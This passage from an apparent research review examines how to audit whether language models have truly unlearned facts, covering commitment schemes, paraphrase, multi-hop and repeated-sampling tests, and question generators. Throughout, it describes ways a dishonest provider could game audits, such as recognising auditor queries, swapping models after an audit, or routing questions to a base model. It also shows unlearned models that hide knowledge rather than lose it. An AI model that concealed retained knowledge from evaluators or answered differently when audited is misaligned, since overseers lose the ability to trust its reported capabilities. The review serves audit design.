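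The commitment is more useful because it lets the auditor choose the check questions after the provider has committed its answers. The auditor can then ask the public service some of the same questions through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. The provider can't know in advance which questions will be checked, so it can't limit its false answers to the others. But it has the full list of candidates and could program its public service to repeat the false answers whenever somebody asks one of them. The auditor would have to reword the questions and judge whether the new answers conflict with the committed ones.

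Free-text answers take more space than the yes-or-no decisions in the fairness experiments, but the database stays manageable because 10,000 answers of two kilobytes each come to 20 megabytes. Judging the answers is harder, since a provider could return a mostly correct explanation with one essential step wrong, and the auditor would have to decide whether that reflects partial forgetting, sabotage or the usual variation between answers.

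With hazardous questions, the larger problem is disclosure. The provider receives all 2,000 candidates, although the audit uses only 400, and can train on all of them before the next round. An auditor who draws forms from a secret item pool would use up the pool five times as fast as one who disclosed only the 400. The provider's database may also contain hundreds of correct answers to dangerous questions, although the auditor can retrieve only the answers to the questions it drew.

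Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, where the provider runs a committed model on encrypted questions that it cannot read. This would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but they consider its computing and communication demands still restrictive, and these would be greater for a large language model. Using the encrypted channel would also reveal who the auditor is. The provider could still commit the substitute model unless the auditor can establish that the committed model is the one customers use.

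### Private knowledge, and random or chosen questions

An auditor may also know roughly how an honest system should answer. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an auditor who holds a dataset with correct labels and suspects any provider whose answers stray too far from them. If the provider knows the dataset, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible, so the dataset must stay private. Even then, the auditor's chance of detecting manipulation depends on how far the correct labels are from passing the fairness test. A provider that must stray far from the labels to look fair reveals the manipulation, but if the labels are already perfectly fair, the probability of detection is zero.

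In the experiments, providers could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of audit questions grew to 5,000, the unfairness they could hide fell to zero on one task, recognising smiles in celebrity photographs. In the three other settings, they could always hide some.

A removal audit resembles the hopeless case. The auditor expects an honestly unlearned model to get the items wrong, and a dishonest provider also gets them wrong, so knowing the correct answers doesn't help the auditor tell the two apart. The auditor's private knowledge may be more useful for testing abilities that the model was supposed to keep. If the provider has substituted a weaker model, that model may do suspiciously badly on neighbouring subjects that the public version handles well.

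In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a provider that answers honestly during the audit and then replaces its model. The new model must repeat the audited answers, since the auditor could ask again, but it can change all the others. If the provider's models can fit any pattern of answers, the largest possible gap in fairness between two models that agree on the audited answers is 2 − (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. After the auditor has covered 10% of each group, the gap can still be 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. It depends only on the number of questions from each group, so no method of choosing questions can beat random sampling in the right proportions.

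Choosing the questions does help against simpler models, whose answers to some questions constrain their answers to others. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a lookup table that can store answers for only some of 1,000 cases and returns "no" for the rest. With 100 questions, the best possible choice beat a random one only when the table could store fewer than about 700 answers.

Large language models can memorise far more than any test form contains, so the pessimistic result should apply to them. As in the finite-query argument, whichever questions the auditor chose, the new model could match the audited answers and keep the rest of the knowledge. A certificate therefore has to name a fixed set of weights, and the auditor needs some way to confirm that the provider still uses them. Chosen questions are still useful when the provider acts in good faith, because its unlearning method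 may have missed a particular topic.

The scoring rule can also make manipulation harder. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a regulator that measures how much harmful content a platform recommends to children. The platform can show the same harmful message in whichever version the automatic detector scores lowest. They propose giving every version the highest score any equivalent version receives.

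In their example, each group of equivalent harmful messages includes a version that scores at least 0.85, while the lowest-scoring harmful version scores 0.10. If the platform's average score may not exceed 0.20, the new rule limits harmful content to 0.20/0.85, or 23.5% of recommendations. Under the original scoring, the limit would be 0.20/0.10, or 200%, so it would not restrict harmful content.

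An unlearning auditor could adapt this by counting a fact as retained if the model reveals it in answer to any of several equivalent questions. A provider would then gain nothing by suppressing the fact for only some of the wordings. But the guarantee covers only the wordings on the auditor's list, and a provider that recognises the auditor can falsify its answers to all of them.

### How many inspections to make

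Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model the enforcement of unlearning directly, so this result needs less translation. The provider chooses the ε of certified removal, where a larger value means weaker unlearning. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, *r*, and fails the provider if any one of them finds a problem. The probability of detection is

P(detection) = 1 − ξ^*r* × e^(−*r*ε)

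where ξ is 1 minus the false-alarm rate of one inspection and minus δ, the small failure probability in the same definition. If ξ is 1 and ε is 0.1, one inspection detects the problem 9.5% of the time, and 30 inspections detect it 95% of the time. These are best-case figures, because the model assumes that every inspection uses the most powerful test the theory allows.

Failing a provider on a single positive result will also fail some providers that unlearned correctly. If each inspection has a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly unlearned model will fail at least one of 30 independent inspections about 79% of the time. An auditor who wants many inspections therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate on each one or a rule that tolerates a few failures.

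Cost may stop the auditor much earlier. In the model, the auditor keeps the fines and pays for the inspections. If a fine equals the cost of 20 inspections and ε is 0.1, the auditor's best choice is about seven inspections, which detect the problem only half the time. Lin and colleagues also find that announcing the number of inspections in advance always improves the auditor's outcome, which the model measures by combining net revenue from fines with the strictness of unlearning. But if the auditor puts enough weight on revenue, it will announce fewer inspections and the provider will unlearn less thoroughly. They advise disclosing the number of inspections, which doesn't imply that an auditor should reveal the questions. The numerical experiments used a handwriting classifier with 7,850 parameters, so they offer little guidance on the values of ε or ξ for a large language model.

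When a test is made of questions, its weakest assumption is that the inspections are independent. Lin and colleagues warn that repeated tests may make correlated errors, which would reduce the benefit of each extra test. Thirty forms built from the same template, or sent from the same recognisable account, could all miss the same retained knowledge. If their errors coincided completely, the 30 forms together would detect the problem 9.5% of the time, the same as a single inspection.

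## Experiments that ask about the same facts in new ways

If unlearning has removed a fact, the model should fail every question about it, however the auditor words the question. Researchers can check this by unlearning with one set of questions, then asking about the same facts in another way and comparing the scores. These experiments test the simplest kind of refreshed form, which keeps the facts and changes only the wording.

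### Small changes to the standard tests

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It excluded optimised attack prompts, other languages and nonsense strings, and asked only what an ordinary user might ask. One test joined two TOFU questions in a single prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model got the first author wrong and the second right, but the unlearned models tended to handle both questions the same way. In the paper's example, a model that had learned to decline questions about forgotten authors refused to name either one. A model using ECO, which detects forbidden questions with a classifier and corrupts them before the model processes them, named both.

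Thaker and colleagues also changed the harmless science questions that accompany WMDP, which check that a model has kept its useful knowledge. In each question, they replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. The right answer stayed in place. The original model's scores generally rose, but the RMU model lost nearly 30 points on college biology and 28 points across all subjects, which left it close to guessing. Certain words apparently triggered RMU's scrambling. These figures measure damage to knowledge that the model should have kept. For knowledge it was meant to forget, the paper gives examples of leaks but no overall rate.

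Thaker and colleagues also showed that a simple method can pass a fixed test. Their filter refused to answer whenever a forgotten author's full name appeared in the question or the reply. It blocked at least 99.7% of TOFU's forget questions and none of the others. A new question that identified the author by birthplace and asked for a genre would get past the filter, as long as the reply left out the name. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory line that the testing software added to many of the harmless questions. Without that line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance.

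### Invented facts and a retrained reference

To interpret a score on new wording, an auditor needs to know how a model without the knowledge would score. Yang and Yeung designed their experiment to supply that comparison. They taught facts linking made-up subjects to made-up objects to nine small open models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model learned four facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept, in three phrasings each, mixed with ordinary encyclopaedia text. As the retraining reference, they trained a second copy of each model in the same way but without the four facts to be forgotten. They used five random seeds for each model, which gave 45 combinations that the paper calls cells. In each cell, they ran several unlearning methods at several settings, producing 820 candidate models in total.

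The usual check compares a candidate with the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung tested the candidates that passed this check on paraphrases that had not been used in any training. They measured the loss in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A model certain of the right answer has a loss of 0, and one that assigns it a probability of 37% (1/*e*) has a loss of 1 nat. Low loss on an invented fact is evidence of retained knowledge, because the model has no other basis for predicting that answer.

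The candidates resembled the reference only on the questions used in the check. On the new paraphrases, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which makes the right answer about 17 times as probable. This difference is about three times the typical variation between retraining runs, which was 0.93 nats.

Whether forgetting carried over to new wording depended on the method. Some methods train the model on particular phrasings, either to make the old answers less likely or to pull its outputs back towards the base model's. Yang and Yeung's screen, which uses held-out paraphrases to compare facts the model was meant to forget with facts it never learned, excluded 77 to 87% of the candidates from these methods. Other methods edit the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change that learning the facts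 had produced. These methods produced more even forgetting across phrasings but damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was supposed to keep.

The screen works only for facts that a clean model can't guess. When Yang and Yeung applied it to TOFU, it excluded all 16 candidates in every run. TOFU's retrained reference model had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget questions, because the invented authors follow patterns that a model can learn from the remaining authors. Unrelated questions that no model had learned had a loss of about 8 nats, and no reasonable unlearning method could reach that level. An auditor who writes new questions about real biology has the same problem, because a model can work out many answers from knowledge it is allowed to keep.

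### A certificate that the reference failed

Yang and Yeung also tried a certificate with fixed pass marks. A candidate had to pass the screen and have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it should keep. It then had to pass a "round trip" test. They retaught it the forgotten facts and checked that it otherwise behaved like the model before unlearning, again to within 0.5 nats. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the conditions.

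The retraining reference did hardly better. It passed the screen in 43 of the 45 cells, but it met the limit for kept facts in 11 and the round-trip limit in 7, and it earned the full certificate in just one. The pass marks were at fault, since even the model before unlearning met the limit for kept facts in only four cells. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats, so earning the certificate required better recall than training had produced.

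When Yang and Yeung set the limits relative to the reference and allowed for variation between retraining runs, 38 candidates in 15 cells passed. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the loosest limits because its retraining runs varied most. When the strictest family's limit was applied to every model, only four candidates passed. In the 15 cells, the candidates that the usual check ranked best averaged 5.17 nats from the reference on the held-out paraphrases, compared with 0.80 nats for those chosen under the new limits. This comparison is biased in favor of the second group because closeness on held-out paraphrases was one of the conditions for choosing them.

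A new form of the test can have the wrong pass mark even if all its questions are good. The safest way to check the pass mark is to give the form to a model known to lack the tested knowledge, but no such reference model exists for a frontier model.

### The worst answer out of many

A stricter approach is to ask about each fact in many ways and count it as forgotten only if the model fails every time. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, applied this rule to 100 questions about five historical episodes, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. Language models wrote 15 paraphrases of each question. The researchers also asked each paraphrase after three questions with answers, drawn from the material the model was meant to retain, which encourages a model to answer. Another language model judged the replies. With this worst-case scoring, the measured share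 of facts that unlearned versions of a Llama model still knew was up to 43 percentage points higher than with one question per fact. On RWKU, with nine paraphrases, the increase was between 6 and 28 points.

However, the same scoring raised the original model's result by 31 points on the historical questions and by 17 on RWKU. More attempts give any model more chances to answer correctly, so part of the increase after unlearning is unrelated to suppressed phrasings. An auditor who moves from one question per fact to 15 needs a new pass mark.

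Even this strict test can miss retained knowledge. One method in the study, GradDiff, makes the answers to be forgotten less likely while training normally on the facts to be kept. After unlearning with five paraphrases of each question, the GradDiff model revealed only 2% of the facts when tested on new paraphrases with worst-case scoring. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, and the figure rose to 51%. With their own method, JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea", the figure rose only from 0% to 3%.

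### Asking the old question again

Repeating a question, like rewording it, can expose leaks. Chatbots usually choose each word at random according to its probability, whereas unlearning tests usually take the most probable word every time. A supposedly forgotten answer may never be the most probable one but still turn up if somebody asks often enough. If each reply has a 1% chance of revealing the fact, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 128 replies will reveal it.

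Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect by drawing 200 replies to each question. Their score is the expected value of the most revealing reply among *k*. If every reply simply counts as leaking or not, this is the probability that at least one of the *k* replies leaks. When *c* of the 200 replies leak, the estimate for a question is

1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*),

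where the fraction is the chance that *k* replies picked from the 200 contain no leak.

They tried this on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One of the unlearning methods was NPO, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, but by smaller amounts as they become less likely. Its leak score rose from 0.206 for one reply to 0.745 for 128 replies to the same questions. The scores hardly rose when the model sampled only from the few most probable words.

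But the retraining reference rose too, from 0.169 to 0.622, although it had never seen the forgotten authors. Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, as Singh and colleagues point out, and others follow the guessable patterns that made Yang and Yeung's screen fail. NPO exceeded the reference by only 0.037 with one reply and 0.123 with 128. An auditor who treated every leak as retained knowledge would fail a model that had lost the facts.

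Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned the test into a training method called RULE. During unlearning, it repeatedly samples the model's replies and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. The best version scored only 0.041 after 128 replies, compared with 0.622 for the retraining reference, so it gives right answers much less often than a model that never learned them. It has probably learned to avoid the right answers, which is useful in a product but doesn't show that the facts were removed.

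### Reversed questions, pictures and other languages

Paraphrases reword a question but give the model the same information and ask for the same answer. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) also vary what the question tells the model and what it asks for. Their protocol, SUITE, covers 25 facts about each of four topics, including the Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle Challenger broke apart. A reverse question supplies the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks when in its flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model must first work out which disaster is meant. (Other researchers build such multi-step questions from a knowledge graph.) Each question comes in 15 variants, and a fact counts as known if the model reveals it in any of them.

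Peleg and colleagues first used only direct questions to train a Llama model to unlearn the Challenger disaster. They then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's wider training set, which adds reverse questions and more varied facts for the model to keep. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that each model still revealed.

| Method | Narrow training, direct questions | Narrow training, all questions | Wider training, all questions |
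|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 100 | – |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 |

RMU seemed to work almost perfectly when tested with direct questions, but the other question types recovered every fact. The reverse questions are weaker evidence because some can be answered by guessing. Very few space shuttles have broken apart, for example, so a model could name the right one without remembering that it did so after 73 seconds. Indirect questions ask for the same answers as direct ones, and adding them alone raised RMU's figure from 4% to 80%. NPO's figure rose only from 16% to 28%, so most of its jump to 96% came from reverse questions. Without a retraining reference, it is unclear how many of the reverse questions a clean model would have guessed correctly.

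For models that process images as well as text, an auditor can also change the picture. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They used five images of each for unlearning and ten new ones for testing, and reworded the questions. Forgetting carried over less well to new images than to new text.

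The largest contrast appeared when the question named the subject instead of showing a picture of it. After RMU, the model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 2.5% of multiple-choice questions about pictured subjects correctly, down from 89%. With the subject named, it still answered 84% correctly, compared with 86% before. RMU had mostly broken the link between the picture and the knowledge. The 2.5% score is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was either avoiding the right option or not giving a usable answer. GradDiff left a higher score with pictures, 14%, but lowered the score with names much further, to 31%. It also cut the score from 87% to 57% on pictures of subjects that were meant to be retained.

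Chew and colleagues also compared real people and landmarks with invented ones that the models had learned about through fine-tuning. With NPO, the models lost most of their knowledge of the invented ones within one pass through the unlearning data, but lost their knowledge of the real ones much more slowly. Yang and Yeung's invented facts may therefore be easier to remove than the facts a certificate would cover.

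Translating a test question changes its wording but keeps the fact being tested. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used a version of TOFU in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. After one unlearning method was applied to Llama 3 in English, the model passed TOFU's statistical comparison with the retraining reference in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

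Lizzo and Heck take the failure as a sign that the information is still accessible in Hindi. That is plausible, but TOFU's comparison fails any model that differs from the reference, in either direction. In their own English results, a method that completely ruined Llama 3 failed by a wider margin than the model with no unlearning. The Hindi result shows that unlearning in one language doesn't carry over evenly to another, but showing that the model still gives the facts in Hindi would require counting its correct answers.

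### Text that is only related

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) change the content of the test as well as the wording. They argue that a model that has unlearned a novel should also do worse on fan fiction based on it. In a pilot experiment, they made a Llama model unlearn a novel, then ran a standard test for traces of training data on the fan fiction. Passages that resembled the novel less in the model's internal representation appeared less forgotten.

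They then automated the search for such passages. Their program fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set and uses it to rephrase sentences from that set, favouring words that fine-tuning made more likely. It also pushes each sentence away from the forget set in the model's internal representation. Finally, it keeps only fluent sentences that are far enough from the forget set and that fine-tuning made clearly more probable. The program needs the model's weights and the forget set, but about 100 sentences are enough for a test.

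Jia and colleagues applied seven measures of forgetting to 18 unlearned models, covering three base models, three forget sets and two methods. In 61.1% of the scenarios, the average scores on the new sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the new sentences usually looked less forgotten.

This figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary questions would expose retained knowledge, because the program selects sentences on which the researchers expected the measures to disagree. The sentences also may not contain the forbidden facts. Training a model on a fantasy novel makes it more likely to write many kinds of fantasy prose, including prose it could have written without reading that novel. Yang and Yeung's paraphrases avoid this ambiguity because each is a question about a specific fact.

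A large supply of related text also lets a provider report results selectively. Jia and colleagues warn that when the forget set must stay secret, as with bioweapons, someone could report only the subset of related text that makes the unlearning look successful.

### Providers that prepare for new wording

These experiments show that a low score often depends on how the questions are phrased, and that new questions can expose suppression that the old ones missed. But nearly all the models came from ordinary unlearning methods, whereas a provider that expects new wording can train for it. Yang and Yeung state that their candidates were produced without knowledge of the certificate.

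The SUITE results suggest that such training can work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for unlearning and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so that a method couldn't succeed by fitting one writer's style. The indirect questions appeared only in the test. Even so, the wider training set cut NPO's figure from 96% to 12% and JensUn's from 12% to 0%. In a further test on all four topics, Peleg and colleagues added prompts in French and Spanish, role-playing and other tricks absent from training. These raised the share of known facts by at most two points. The wider training didn't help RMU at all. The other methods may have removed the facts or only suppressed them more broadly, and question scores can't distinguish the two. The GradDiff model that went from 2% to 51% after unrelated fine-tuning had also passed a test made of new paraphrases.

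Yang and Yeung built one model that new wording should barely affect. It sent any question that named a forgotten subject to the base model, which had never learned the facts, and all other questions to the model that had. Paraphrases that kept the name therefore also went to the base model. The screen still rejected this model in 35 of 45 cells, because the two models behaved slightly differently on facts that neither had learned. A more careful provider might remove that difference, but indirect questions would be harder to route because they leave out the name.

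None of the studies covered here trains a model against one round of questions and then follows it through later rounds. SUITE comes closest, but it changes question writers only once, and its developers were trying to make unlearning succeed. A direct experiment would start with a model known to hold the facts and give a simulated provider the old test form and the method for generating new ones. The provider could adapt after each round, and the researchers would use a retraining reference and a recovery test to check whether falling scores meant the knowledge was gone.

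## Experiments that generate the questions automatically

Rewording gives an auditor new questions about the same facts, but a provider that has seen one round knows which facts to work on. A rotating test therefore also needs new facts, each with a correct answer. What a low score means depends largely on where a program gets these facts. Researchers have tried three sources: what the model could state before unlearning, the texts it is supposed to forget, and facts that the program makes up.

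### What the model knew before unlearning

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, built a generator that needs only the original model and the name of whatever it should forget. Their running example is the novelist Stephen King, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The program asks the original model about King from ten angles, such as basic facts, connections to other people and lesser-known details. A language model breaks the answers into links between two things, for example "Stephen King – wrote – *The Shining*".
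2. The program then asks about the things that turned up, and about the things those answers mention. The result is a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts. A decay factor keeps it from growing too fast. At a setting of 0.8, each further layer adds 80% as many entries as the one before, so the graph for one of RWKU's famous people had on average 57.6 entries after one layer, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three.
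3. The original model rates how relevant each link is to King, which gets rid of entries such as "books". It also judges whether two names mean the same thing, and the program merges "Stephen King" with "Stephen Edwin King".
4. The program follows paths through the graph and turns them into questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step, or hop. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two, and asking whom that author married takes three. It samples 100 paths of each kind.
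5. It keeps only the questions that the original model answers correctly.

Shah and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions about the people in RWKU that the models still answered correctly. ULD subtracts the predictions of an assistant model that has learned the forget set, and task vectors subtract the change in weights from extra training on that set.

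| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

The original model did worst on the three-hop questions, yet the unlearned models did best on them. As a share of the original model's scores, the unlearned models' scores doubled from 20% on one-hop questions to 40% on three-hop questions. The averages were almost the same for TOFU's invented authors, and for two other models tested on RWKU's people. Using an alias for the intermediate entity in a two-hop question raised the average by another 2.4 points.

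To explain the pattern, Shah and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. When they asked the model directly who wrote *The Shining*, King's name appeared in the middle layers. When they asked the two-hop question, the book appeared in the early layers and King only in the later ones. Unlearning may mostly disrupt the middle layers and so leave the two-hop route intact. They present this as a qualitative account of one example, and it has not been tested quantitatively.

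The model may have inferred some of the multi-hop answers instead of remembering them. Longer questions contain more clues, and a model can sometimes work out a fact from others it was allowed to keep. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists several related tests, including Eval-DU, which looks specifically for facts that a model can recover by deduction. Without a retraining reference, we can't tell how many three-hop questions a clean model would get right. The sample was also small, since each run unlearned only two people (1% of the 200 targets) and the scores average three runs.

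Shah and colleagues validated the generated questions against older tests, without checking any by hand. Their graphs contained the facts behind 78% of RWKU's 13,131 questions and 66% of TOFU's 4,000. If a question expected several book titles, they counted one title as enough. The generated questions also ranked the 12 methods in much the same order as the older ones. For forgetting, the rank correlation was 0.87 with RWKU and 0.79 with TOFU, where 1 means an identical order. For knowledge the models should have kept, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.58, respectively.

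An auditor can't set a pass mark from a similar ranking alone. The 12 methods averaged about 38 on RWKU's own questions, which include adversarial prompts, but 27 on the generated ones, even though the original model scored lower on RWKU's (77 against 93). The two scales differ, because RWKU measures word overlap with the right answer. Still, these results don't suggest that the generated questions were harder to pass, and an auditor who switched to them while keeping the old pass mark might have made certification easier.

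The method takes little compute. Each entry in the graph requires at least three model calls, and a whole graph took between 228 and 1,942. The auditor can reuse the graph for every unlearned version of the same model.

The limits that Shah and colleagues acknowledge matter more for certification than the cost. Models readily generate facts about famous people, but they often give inconsistent answers on expert subjects like those in WMDP. A fact that the model doesn't produce while the graph is being built is left out, even if a well-aimed question would draw it out. The generator is therefore weakest where governments would most want a certificate. The graph also differs between runs, so two auditors would set different tests, and it stays fixed once built. Finally, the method works poorly when the model should forget one text and keep a closely related one. For MUSE's Harry Potter task,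 where the model has to forget the novels but keep the fan pages, Shah and colleagues had to take their targets from MUSE's own questions.

In an audit, the provider supplies the original model, which creates a problem that research doesn't have. A dishonest provider could hand over a version that already withholds the most sensitive facts, so the test would include no questions about them.

### Questions written from the forget set

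A generator that works from the documents doesn't depend on what the model outputs. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe one called LUCID and apply it to MUSE's two tasks, the BBC articles and the Harry Potter books.

LUCID builds one knowledge graph from the texts to be forgotten and another from the texts to be kept. It first works out whom each pronoun refers to, then extracts the facts with a small specialised model. The forget texts yielded 24,763 facts for the news task and 41,123 for the books. LUCID then deletes every fact that appears in both graphs, since a properly unlearned model may still know it. This removed about a third of the facts in each task. Jiang and colleagues illustrate such knowledge with the question of when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland (1472). DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, receives each remaining fact with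 its source passage and writes questions that can be answered from the passage alone.

The result was 69,609 questions about the news and 111,855 about the books, roughly four per fact. MUSE has 100 for the same purpose. By LUCID's reckoning, MUSE's questions touched 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. In the case of the books, 84% of the facts they touched also appeared in the texts to be kept. (This matching is generous, because it counts a fact as touched if a question mentions the two things it links.)

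A model unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent completely answered 13,298 of the news form's original 126,224 questions, but only 3,702 after the shared facts were deleted. It had answered about 17% of the deleted questions and 5% of the rest, so an auditor who left the shared facts in would have mistaken a lot of permitted knowledge for failed unlearning.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that LUCID finds hundreds of times as many retained facts as MUSE does, but most of that increase comes from asking hundreds of times as many questions. The change produced by unlearning is more informative. The same method cut the number of complete answers by 45% on MUSE's news questions (from 33 to 18) and by 21% on LUCID's (from 4,688 to 3,702). For the books, the reductions were 76% and 26%. With task vectors, the number of complete answers to LUCID's news questions rose slightly, to 4,853.

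The small form may have made unlearning look two or three times as effective as it was, but some of the complete answers may be guesses that any model would make, which unlearning wouldn't reduce. LUCID, unlike Shah and colleagues' generator, doesn't discard questions that the original model couldn't answer. MUSE comes with retrained reference models, so putting LUCID's questions to them would show how much of the knowledge that seems to remain is real.

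### How much a faulty question matters

Jiang and colleagues checked the output for 100 passages from each task by hand. The questions were nearly always clear, but the extracted facts were accurate only 76% of the time for the news and 61% for the books. Because the question writer also had the original passage, it corrected some of these errors. The final answers agreed with the source in 91% of cases for the news and 84% for the books.

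Even at an error rate of 16%, wrong answer keys do limited damage in a test of removal. They mostly make a retained fact look forgotten, and the auditor can compensate with more items. If a model can still answer 5% of the questions in a domain, the auditor needs 59 short-answer items with correct keys to detect this with 95% probability, or 70 items if 16% of the keys are wrong.

Questions about things the model is allowed to know do far more harm. Suppose one item in ten is like this and an honestly unlearned model answers all of them. It would get all 59 items wrong only 0.2% of the time, so a strict auditor would fail almost every honest provider. LUCID's deletion step only partly prevents this. It removes facts whose names and relation match exactly, so a differently worded version survives. It also compares the forget set only with the texts supplied for keeping, whereas a commercial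 model was trained on much of the public internet.

LUCID needs no expert to write the questions. Its algorithm calls the question-writing model once per fact, or about 17,000 times for the news and 27,000 times for the books. Most of the remaining work would be checking which facts belong to the forget set.

### Questions that the forget texts don't answer

WMDP publishes both questions and texts for unlearning, but unlike LUCID, it doesn't tie each question to a passage. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how well the questions and texts match after their unlearning method had little effect on WMDP's cybersecurity score. They searched the texts for every word of seven or more letters in each correct answer, excluding common filler words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

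Many of these matches do not reflect shared knowledge. Hu and colleagues inspected the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one that did. In another, the right answer mentioned a special character in a password, and the search had matched it to the word "specially" in a document about graphics memory on Android phones. Another question required the reader to work through a short program by hand, so the answer could not be learned as a fact from any document. They estimate that the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions can actually be learned from the texts.

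This estimate is rough because finding one in a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 70%, so the texts might teach a third of the answers or hardly any. The search also misses answers that contain no long word. Hu and colleagues didn't inspect the biology matches, and a word as common as "protein" is long enough to produce one, so the figure of 92.9% is less reassuring than it looks.

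Even so, the analysis suggests that WMDP's cybersecurity questions measure ability in a subject more than memory of particular documents. SHRED, which targets the most informative words in the forget texts, lowered the score by only three to five points. RMU lowers it much further, and Hu and colleagues think this is because RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including matters the texts never covered.

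A certificate can therefore state either that a model has lost what it learned from certain documents or that it has lost a capability, whatever the source. Questions generated from the forget set can support the first claim, which is the one a newspaper or a novelist cares about. A government worried about biological weapons needs the second, because it cares whether the model can still help someone make them. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the unwanted knowledge. For example, a model could pass every question LUCID generated about a hundred papers and still know the same methods from another paper.

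### Biology and chemistry questions from papers

To test the wider claim, an auditor would need questions drawn from across the scientific literature. Several projects generated such questions in 2026, but their purpose was to measure models' ability rather than whether knowledge had been removed, and they avoided hazardous content.

In *LG-Bench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract concepts from recent papers in biology, chemistry and medicine and to write multiple-choice questions about them. Three other models then judged each question. Of 13,250 questions, 10,597 passed, and four experts with doctorates then removed 397 of those (3.7%). The experts seem to have checked only the questions that the judges had flagged and a sample of the others, so the error rate in the finished set could be higher or lower than 3.7%.

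The yield is much smaller in chemistry when the questions must be based on a written explanation. *ChemExplain* (2026) extracted 24,302 molecules and reactions from the figures of about 5,000 papers, but only 1,264 had a suitable explanation in the text. A model judge accepted 1,180 of the resulting questions, and eight experts rated 600 of those to check the judge's reliability. This is about one usable question for every four papers. At that rate, a narrow field with a few hundred relevant papers might supply enough questions for only one or two forms.

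Model judges can miss serious faults. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) uses harmless biology questions close to WMDP's topics to test whether unlearning damages neighbouring knowledge. GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's biology questions into 25 categories and wrote four safe, doctorate-level questions for each. Three models, including GPT-5.2, confirmed that the questions were correct and required specialist knowledge. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions made in the same way, but not the biology questions, because checking those would have taken highly specialised experts too long.

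A Llama model with only eight billion parameters then answered all 100 biology questions correctly. It scored 69% on WMDP's biology questions and 75% on ordinary school and college biology. The generated questions may have been easy, or their wording may have given the answers away, a possibility that other experiments have examined directly. Either way, three model judges had wrongly certified the questions as difficult. In a removal test, such questions would lead an auditor to fail models that lack the forbidden knowledge.

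Outside biology, careful generation can produce few errors. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated questions from textbook chapters. Experts spent about 24 minutes per question solving a random sample, and found mistakes in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance questions. The paper cites error rates of 5% and 6.5% for two well-known tests that people compiled. But textbooks state settled facts, which probably makes it easier to generate questions from them than from new research papers.

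Generating hazardous questions poses a problem that none of these projects faced. Diamant and colleagues rely on a commercial model's safeguards to stop it from writing anything dangerous. An auditor who wanted questions like WMDP's would need a capable model without those safeguards, and would have to protect both the model and its output.

### Facts invented by rule

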